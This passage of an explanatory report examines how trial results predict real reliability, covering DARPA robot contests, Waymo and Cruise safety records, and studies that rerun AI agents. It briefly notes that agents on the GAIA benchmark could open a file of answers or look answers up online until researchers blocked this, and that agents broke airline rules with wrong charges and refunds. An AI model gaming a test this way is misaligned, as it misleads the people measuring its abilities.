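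| Success rate per run | At least one of two succeeds | Both succeed | Ten in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 96% | 64% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% | 35% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 98% | 90% |

The Robotics Challenge Finals counted only the better of each robot's two runs. No robot completed the course on both days, so none would have passed if DARPA had required two full runs. Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Robot Finishes Third In DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Spice, 2015), had the subheading "CHIMP Completes All Disaster Response Tasks", which was true of CHIMP's better run.

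These percentages also assume that the runs are independent. If the same hidden fault decided both runs, a machine with a 50% success rate would pass both half the time instead of a quarter of the time, and a second try would not help it. Real machines are probably somewhere in between. Language models also vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single reply from a small model matched the majority result of 20 runs on the same prompt 92.5% of the time.

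### Why the best of many tends to slip back

A contest result reflects both lasting ability and luck on the day. The winner of a large field probably had more than its share of both, and only the ability carries over to the next event. If *r* is the share of the differences in score that comes from lasting ability, then, as a rough rule,

expected next score = average + *r* × (this score − average)

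When luck and ability matter equally, a winner that scored 20 points above average should score about 10 points above average next time. In the extreme case where all 23 entrants are equally good and each has a one-in-five chance of finishing, four or five will finish on average. One of those will win, and its chance of finishing the next race will still be one in five. Stanley's test record makes this case implausible for 2005, but no one could have ruled it out from the list of finishers alone.

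Robohub noted that CHIMP led after the first day but could not repeat its success, and that Carnegie Mellon had a history of losing early leads in these contests. Leaders slip back in any contest where luck matters, so the pattern needs no special explanation, though it may reflect how the university's teams prepared.

Organisers of machine-learning competitions can measure how much of a ranking is luck by scoring the same entries again on different data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses two cases. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American teenagers, including their school grades. When researchers repeatedly redrew the test set from the same families, a different model came first at predicting grades more than half the time. For ImageNet, a test of image recognition, another group collected new pictures by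 the original method. The models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same.

So a ranking can remain accurate even when the scores do not, but it can also be mostly noise. Which happens probably depends on how far apart the entrants are; in the Fragile Families Challenge, all the models did poorly. A buyer choosing between two vehicles mainly needs the ranking, but a regulator deciding whether to allow either on the road needs the actual failure rate.

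### Why four winners cannot settle the question

To find out whether rank predicts later success, someone would have to track the losing teams too. If nine in ten winners later built successful products, but nine in ten losers did as well, winning would not predict success. The race histories suggest this is a real concern, since the most influential sensor and several company founders came from teams that did not win.

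Contest results also can't be correlated with later reliability among winners, because every winner came first. Using their scores instead would mean comparing finishing times in a desert race with points for tasks such as turning valves. Even on a common scale, four pairs of numbers would be too few to show much. If contest scores and later outcomes were unrelated, they would still rank the four machines in the same order about 4% of the time, because there are only 24 possible orders. A strong correlation of 0.8 among four cases would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to nearly 1, so the true relationship could be strongly negative.

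Three cases are also too few to show that challenge winners rarely enter service. Stanley, Boss and DRC-Hubo all failed to do so, but by the exact version of the zero-failure formula, three misses out of three are still compatible with a chance of up to 63% that a winner enters service. The histories are useful mainly because they show how particular machines fell short, which a correlation would not show.

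### What carries a score from the test to use

DARPA helped create modern AI testing. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in the late 1980s, after years of grand promises from researchers, the agency began funding work on concrete problems with shared data and scoring the results on examples the developers had not seen. They borrow from validity theory, which psychologists developed to work out what someone can conclude from a test score. In the version they use, validity belongs to the conclusion, not the test, so the same score can support one claim but not another.

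Arguing from a test score to performance in actual use takes several steps, each with its own assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the whole argument can fail if one step does. The table applies four of these steps to Stanley's win.

| Step | What has to be true | Stanley in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| From the test items to new items of the same kind | The entrant had no access to the items; they are a random sample; there are enough of them | Teams saw the route only two hours before the start, but DARPA chose one route, and 132 miles is a small sample |
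| From this test to related tests | Performance holds up when the task, the conditions or the scoring changes | Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks |
| From tests to the task itself | The test covers the essential parts of the task, and the score reflects success at it | Supply convoys meet other vehicles and enemies; the race had no moving obstacles |
| From the score to a decision | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to the groups affected and has no harmful side effects | The fastest car won, whatever it cost to build or maintain |

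Statistics deals mainly with the first step. Driving more miles in the same desert would have given a better estimate of Stanley's failure rate there, but would never have shown how it handled a junction. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a weaker assumption may be enough for a modest claim. For example, a buyer who wants a vehicle for a fenced desert test range can ignore most of the table.

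### "It can", "it cannot" and "it will dependably"

People use trial results to support three kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

One genuine success is enough to prove that a system can do a task. Stanley's desert crossing proved that a driverless car could cross a desert in 2005, and no later failure changes that. The proof covers only the conditions under which the system succeeded, including any help it had. The Robotics Challenge, for example, showed only that a robot and its trained operators could complete the course together. A surprising success is still worth repeating, in case the judges made a mistake or the machine was extraordinarily lucky.

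A failed attempt is usually weak evidence that a system cannot do something. No vehicle finished the desert race in 2004, but five finished a similar one the next year. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models have the same problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it, but that failing to get the output with one method is almost no evidence that other methods would fail too.

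A failed attempt to elicit dangerous behaviour is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable if the attempt was a good one. Kaur gives an invented example of a testing method that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is acceptable become nine times higher. For a rare harm, it would take about 4,400 clean replies to a fixed list of prompts to shift the odds as much. This is a good argument for using skilled testers, but the hard part is knowing that the method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models, which testers can check only on models already known to be dangerous.

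**"It will do so dependably."** Testing this claim takes many runs under realistic conditions, with every failure counted. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 runs that resemble those uses, with no failures. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests for testing chatbots, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies at about 0.6% for requests of that kind, or about 5,800 per million.

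Kaur nevertheless argues that such tests have some value. If a model gives harmful replies either 1% or 0.5% of the time, a run of 520 clean replies shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A test of ordinary size can therefore provide useful evidence about common harms but very little about rare catastrophic ones.

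For some systems, the required testing time is impractically long. Regulators expect critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and the rule of three would require three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, because the faults that appear often are found and fixed first.

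Two decades later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. That left more doubt about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked each run as a success or a failure could be trusted. Marking was a problem in the AI Cyber Challenge, where around 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check in the laboratory turned out to be wrong, and repeating the same checks would not have caught them.

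## Crash and recall records of driverless cars in service

Driverless taxis are the only descendants of the DARPA challenges that have been used enough for their reliability to be measured. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, more than four million times the distance Boss drove to win the Urban Challenge. Over those miles they crashed far less often than human drivers would have. But Waymo has had to recall its software several times for failures that barely show up in the crash figures, and in November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways.

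### Waymo's crash figures

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts are calculated from these. It shows its confidence intervals only as bars on a chart, so the intervals in the table come from a standard calculation on the counts. That calculation treats the human rate as exact, so the intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

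The first row is based on only three crashes. The gap is still too large to be luck across the whole fleet, but it could be luck in some cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time.

The benefit also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include crashes where another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

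### How the human benchmark works

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Because some areas are more dangerous than others, they give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

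Waymo reports each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human rate it is compared with must also be based on crashed vehicles. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

The last step corrects for crashes that are never reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that these make up 32% of crashes with injuries, so the recorded human rate is divided by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. The correction favors Waymo, which has to report every injury crash to the federal government. Without it, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, because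 nobody has a good estimate for airbag crashes, so those two comparisons probably understate the human rate.

### Checks and criticisms

The method comes from three peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In 2024, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues built the human benchmarks, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied them to 7.1 million driverless miles. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied them to 56.7 million. Waymo's own researchers led all three papers, which is a reason to want outside checks. Outsiders can make them because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers.

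Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, has provided a partial check using insurance claims instead of police reports. Its researchers worked with Waymo, so they were not fully independent. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The age of the average car on the road could explain some of this gap, but Waymo still had 86% and 90% fewer claims than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

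Waymo's cars have no driver and often no passenger, so there are fewer people inside to hurt. This must account for some of the difference in injuries. But airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

The criticism that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers is harder to answer. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober, careful taxi driver would want a different comparison. Waymo says it can't make one from public data, because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. The benchmark also ignores the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities gets much snow.

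Waymo (2026) published a comment from Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, who said that the consistency of the results across cities supports the conclusions. That seems right for injuries on city streets, where the gap is much larger than any of these objections could plausibly explain.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to establish their rate of deaths. Waymo acknowledges this and does not report fatal crashes separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. Their formula requires 275 million miles, so Waymo would fall just short even if its cars had caused no deaths. Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or worse may include deaths. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has often criticised the industry's safety claims, has long argued that companies need far more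 miles before they can claim to save lives.

Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurately the simulation models what the people and cars would have done.

### The school buses

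Crash counts leave out cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. They also combine crashes from every version of Waymo's software, so a dangerous change may have little effect on the average.

One such change came with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo describes it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Its cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly detected that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July, but those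 miles could not have revealed the fault because the release introduced it later.

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped for a bus on 22 September, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. The agency had only this one incident on file, but it considered earlier incidents very likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

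Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service and said its fixes were sufficient. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall, which is a formal notice of a safety defect, for 3,067 vehicles whose software it had already replaced.

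The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials pointed to at least three incidents after the fix. A school transport official who had lent Waymo seven buses for four hours of tests in a car park said that two or three more violations followed.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the software's reasoning about priority vehicles would not have prevented this. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus.

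On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had counted happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" and has "received no citations since March". The post also reports that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

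"Most came after the fix" may be less serious than it sounds, because it doesn't account for miles driven. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles at the rate NHTSA gave. In the following year the fleet drove at least 100 million more. Even if the violation rate had fallen by 80%, more than half the incidents could still have come after the fix. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, since a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and schools close for the summer. The later incidents show that the problem was not fully solved in November 2025, but it is impossible to tell how much the fix reduced it without the confidential total and the dates.

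### Construction zones, floods and emergency crews

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to EVwire. Its crash comparison covers only surface streets, so the 95% and 82% figures exclude freeway driving.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. One was on 11 April and five were on 19 April in Phoenix, where the cars drove past ramp closure signs. The other seven were on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

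Thirteen entries on three days are a good example of the clustering that Salako and Zhao described. Human drivers vary, and one driver's mistake is usually weak evidence about how the next will drive. But cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake at the same set of cones. A fleet's failures can therefore occur close together, in one place and within hours, even if its average failure rate is low.

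Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The cars started using freeways again on 25 June, and Waymo finished updating them on 29 June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, and within days three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

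California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem. Waymo said that none of these entries had caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have raised a freeway crash rate either.

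Some weaknesses stay hidden for years because the conditions that expose them are rare. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the recall. It kept its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, making the service more reliable by limiting the conditions in which it operated.

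Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of cases in 2023 in which Waymo and Cruise cars blocked its vehicles or drove into emergency scenes. If a car delays an ambulance and the patient dies as a result, crash records would not show it. Problems with emergency crews and police have continued. California's freeway ban followed an incident in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The second of the November 2026 recalls concerned police directing traffic by hand, after a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal, something briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car was then in a collision.

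### Cruise

Cruise, the General Motors company that was once Waymo's main rival, lost its driverless permits in California after a single crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

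Three weeks later, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting what the cars had done. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. A year later, the company admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxis the following month.

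The crash is weak evidence about whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers on average. The cars had driven roughly five million miles without a driver, mostly in San Francisco. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark for that city, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the same distance. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, ruling out a fault that common would take at least 30 million miles without such an injury, about six times as many as Cruise had driven.

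The crash revealed a dangerous response that no human driver would be likely to make, and the company hid that response from the regulators who licensed its cars. Waymo has so far been more open, and its recall filings list its failures by date. Regulators have restricted where Waymo's cars can go but have not shut the service down. A fielded system's reliability depends partly on how its operator reacts to failures, which neither a race nor a crash rate measures.

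### What each stage of release tested

According to Paoletto, Waymo tests its cars in a new city first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, before it opens a service to the public. Each stage exposes the cars to something the DARPA races left out. By November 2026, Waymo operated in 15 cities.

| Stage | What it tested that a race had not |
|---|---|
| Public roads with a safety driver | Pedestrians, traffic lights and careless drivers, over months, with someone on board to prevent most of the harm |
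| Selected riders, no safety driver, a limited area | Whether the car could deal with its own failures when nobody on board could take over |
| Rides open to the public | Routes and times that passengers chose, and daily upkeep of a fleet |
| More cities, and airports | Whether performance carried over to different roads and local driving habits |
| Freeways | High speeds, closed lanes and police slowing traffic |

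A race has to run its whole test at once, in public. In a staged release, the early and least certain versions drive few miles in easy places, so their failures harm fewer people. The company can also withdraw, as Waymo did from flooded roads and freeways. But success at one stage is weak evidence about the next, because the operating conditions change. Waymo's expansion to Atlanta went well, with 86% fewer injury crashes in its first 5.4 million driverless miles there than human drivers would have had, but its expansion to freeways did not go well.

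Remote help continues through all these stages. When a car meets something unusual, it can ask a person for more information, although its own software still does the driving. DARPA did not allow such help in its road races. Waymo says remote help is part of why it has been able to expand safely, and an outside audit found that its programme follows the industry's best practice. The crash figures therefore measure the cars and their remote helpers together, much as scores in the Robotics Challenge measured robots and their operators.

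Besides making mistakes, as in Austin, helpers can be too few to keep up with requests. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos reached dark traffic lights at the same time and sent requests for confirmation before crossing. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the stationary cars added to the congestion. A test with one car and an attentive helper would not have found this problem, which came from the size of the fleet.

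Before releasing new software, Waymo also checks it against acceptance criteria and assembles a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is reasonable. It later uses the crash record to check that process. The record on city streets supports the process well. But the software release whose cars drove past school buses presumably met the criteria too, as did the freeway service, whose cars were driving past closure signs within five months of its opening.

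## Experiments that run AI agents repeatedly and disturb their conditions

Waymo needed years of driving to measure how often its cars crash, but a researcher can give an AI agent the same task twenty times in a day, then break one of its tools or reword its instructions and run it again. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or an airline's booking system. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold, carries out its commands and returns the results.

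Developers usually report an agent's accuracy on a benchmark, which is the average share of tasks it solves, and they often measure it in a single run. An agent that scores 60% could always solve the same 60% of the tasks, or it could solve every task six times in ten. The first kind of agent is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

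Programmers had long used a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries at a task succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper behind a customer service benchmark of the same name, added pass^k, the chance that all *k* tries succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

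where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents try two tasks four times each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Accuracy | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 17% | 83% |

Agent B's four runs at a task, two successes and two failures, form six possible pairs. One pair contains both successes, so the chance that two randomly chosen runs both succeed is 1/6. One pair contains both failures, so the chance that at least one of the two succeeds is 5/6.

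The right score depends on how the agent is used. A programmer with a good automatic test can let an agent try ten times and keep the version that works, so pass@k is the right score. Pass@k also suits a test of whether a model can help with an attack, since an attacker can usually try again. An airline needs pass^k, because each customer has only one conversation with the agent.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a τ-bench result in which OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on average, but only 25% on all eight tries. If every task had had the same 61% chance of being solved and the runs had been independent, GPT-4o would have solved only 2% of the tasks on all eight tries. The real agent was partly like Agent A in that it solved some tasks nearly every time.

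### How the Princeton study measured reliability

The broadest study of this kind is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and four colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

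They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve measures. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used | Run each task five times and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the disturbance by normal accuracy, with a cap of 1 |
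| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | Compliance; severity of harm | Have another AI model look for broken rules and grade the damage |

Outcome consistency depends on *p*, the share of a task's runs that succeed. The score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if all runs turn out alike and 0 if they split evenly. Here is how it works on three tasks:

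| | Successes in five runs | *p* | (2*p* − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Task 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Task 3 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Average | 3 | 0.6 | 0.79 |

Task 3 earns full marks although the agent never solved it, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy. An early draft used a formula that gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result, so this agent would have scored 0.67. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

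The runs differed even at the settings that make a model's output least random, partly because servers do not always do arithmetic in the same order.

To test robustness to faults, the researchers wrapped the agent's tools in software that interfered with 20% of calls by imitating timeouts, server errors, network failures and damaged replies. They also changed the formats, for instance by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or turning 14:00:00 into 2:00 PM. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each task's instructions in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user.

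Two of these disturbances were weaker than they sound. According to the published pseudocode, the fault software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls would leave the agent with an error to handle. The rewordings can also make a task easier. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and an example rewording names Paris, which saves the agent two steps.

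To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished. Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether it reports more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines the two and is calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result.

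The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety stays out of the average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster. It has its own score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

On Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, 6.4% of tasks involve a violation, with an average severity of 0.6, so the safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. Scoring safety separately only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is also an average. An agent that did the worst kind of damage in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore advise treating safety as a hard limit rather than trading it off against other qualities.

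### Accuracy rose much faster than reliability

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives results averaged over both benchmarks. The table shows the oldest model in the study, one from 2025, and three of the newest.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 17% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
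| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Accuracy more than quadrupled in two years, while the overall reliability score rose from 0.69 to 0.85. The best score of any model was 0.87. The gains were smaller on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. GPT-5.5 was no more reliable there than its predecessor, and its consistency was only 0.61, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench.

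Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but took them in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied a lot, which makes costs hard to budget. Small models were often as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task.

Most models lost little accuracy with tool faults and changed formats, but rewording lowered the accuracy of some. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal accuracy after rewording.

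Calibration improved clearly, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was nearly useless for picking out their mistakes. An owner who wants to send doubtful cases to a human needs good discrimination, because confidence that is accurate on average does not show which cases those are.

Recent models broke far fewer rules in τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

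### How well the conclusion holds up

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that better accuracy does not automatically make agents reliable. The overall score is weak evidence for this because its parts improved by very different amounts. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, consistency and robustness each rose by 0.05 and predictability rose by 0.38, so about four fifths of the total gain came from predictability.

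Predictability is also the part most closely tied to accuracy. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, each success adds no error and each failure adds the maximum, so its Brier-based predictability score equals its accuracy. The agents came close to this on τ-bench because all of them were severely overconfident. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with 82% accuracy and a predictability of 0.83, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 59% and 0.60. Much of the apparent gain in reliability therefore came from counting the gain in accuracy twice.

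That would make real progress on reliability even slower than the overall score suggests. But the other two parts left little room for improvement. Robustness started at 0.92, and consistency started high because Claude 3 Haiku failed so steadily. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page shows 20.5% accuracy, an outcome consistency of 0.76 and an overall reliability of 0.70, though few customers would call that agent 70% reliable. An agent that improves from failing almost every task to solving most of them may also become less consistent along the way, as it begins to succeed on some attempts at tasks it used to fail every time.

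A reviewer for PREreview, a site that publishes reviews of draft papers, objected to the equal weights because a bank and a research assistant would worry about different failures. The reviewer also suspected that some measures overlap. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the Princeton measures but reports each one separately and sets minimum results before the runs start. This seems better than any choice of weights, because a strong result on one measure then cannot make up for a dangerous one on another.

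An agent can vary its sequence of actions between runs and still do equally good work. A coding agent, for example, might write its tests before or after the program. The variation makes an agent harder to audit, but it may also help the agent get around obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving the measure out where flexibility matters. Leaving it out here raises the overall scores of Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash by about 0.01 each, so the gap between them stays the same.

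The narrow choice of tests is a more serious limit. The study used 26 airline tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on that benchmark. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a scaffold with better retries or checks might have made the same models steadier.

Benchmark faults can also look like agent faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability was 0.56 on the original airline tasks but 0.78 on the corrected set, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. On GAIA, the researchers found that agents could open a file containing the answers or look them up on public websites, and they blocked both routes before producing the final results.

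Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in *New Paper*, a post about the first draft, that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also estimated that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% to make the question of reliability irrelevant for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

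### Newer models on repeated tasks

The Princeton results include no models newer than May 2026. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested newer models by repeating tasks, but did not test faults or confidence. They ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to software. A program checked the final state of the records and accepted any sequence of actions that led to the right result. An extra, unwanted change counted as a failure.

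| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 tries | All-20 score as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52% | 11% | 21% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57% | 18% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 47% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |

Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same average score, but GPT-6 Astra had more than twice as many tasks that it solved in every run. Someone choosing between them by the usual benchmark score would miss this difference. Qwen3.8-27B was highly inconsistent, solving 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% in every run.

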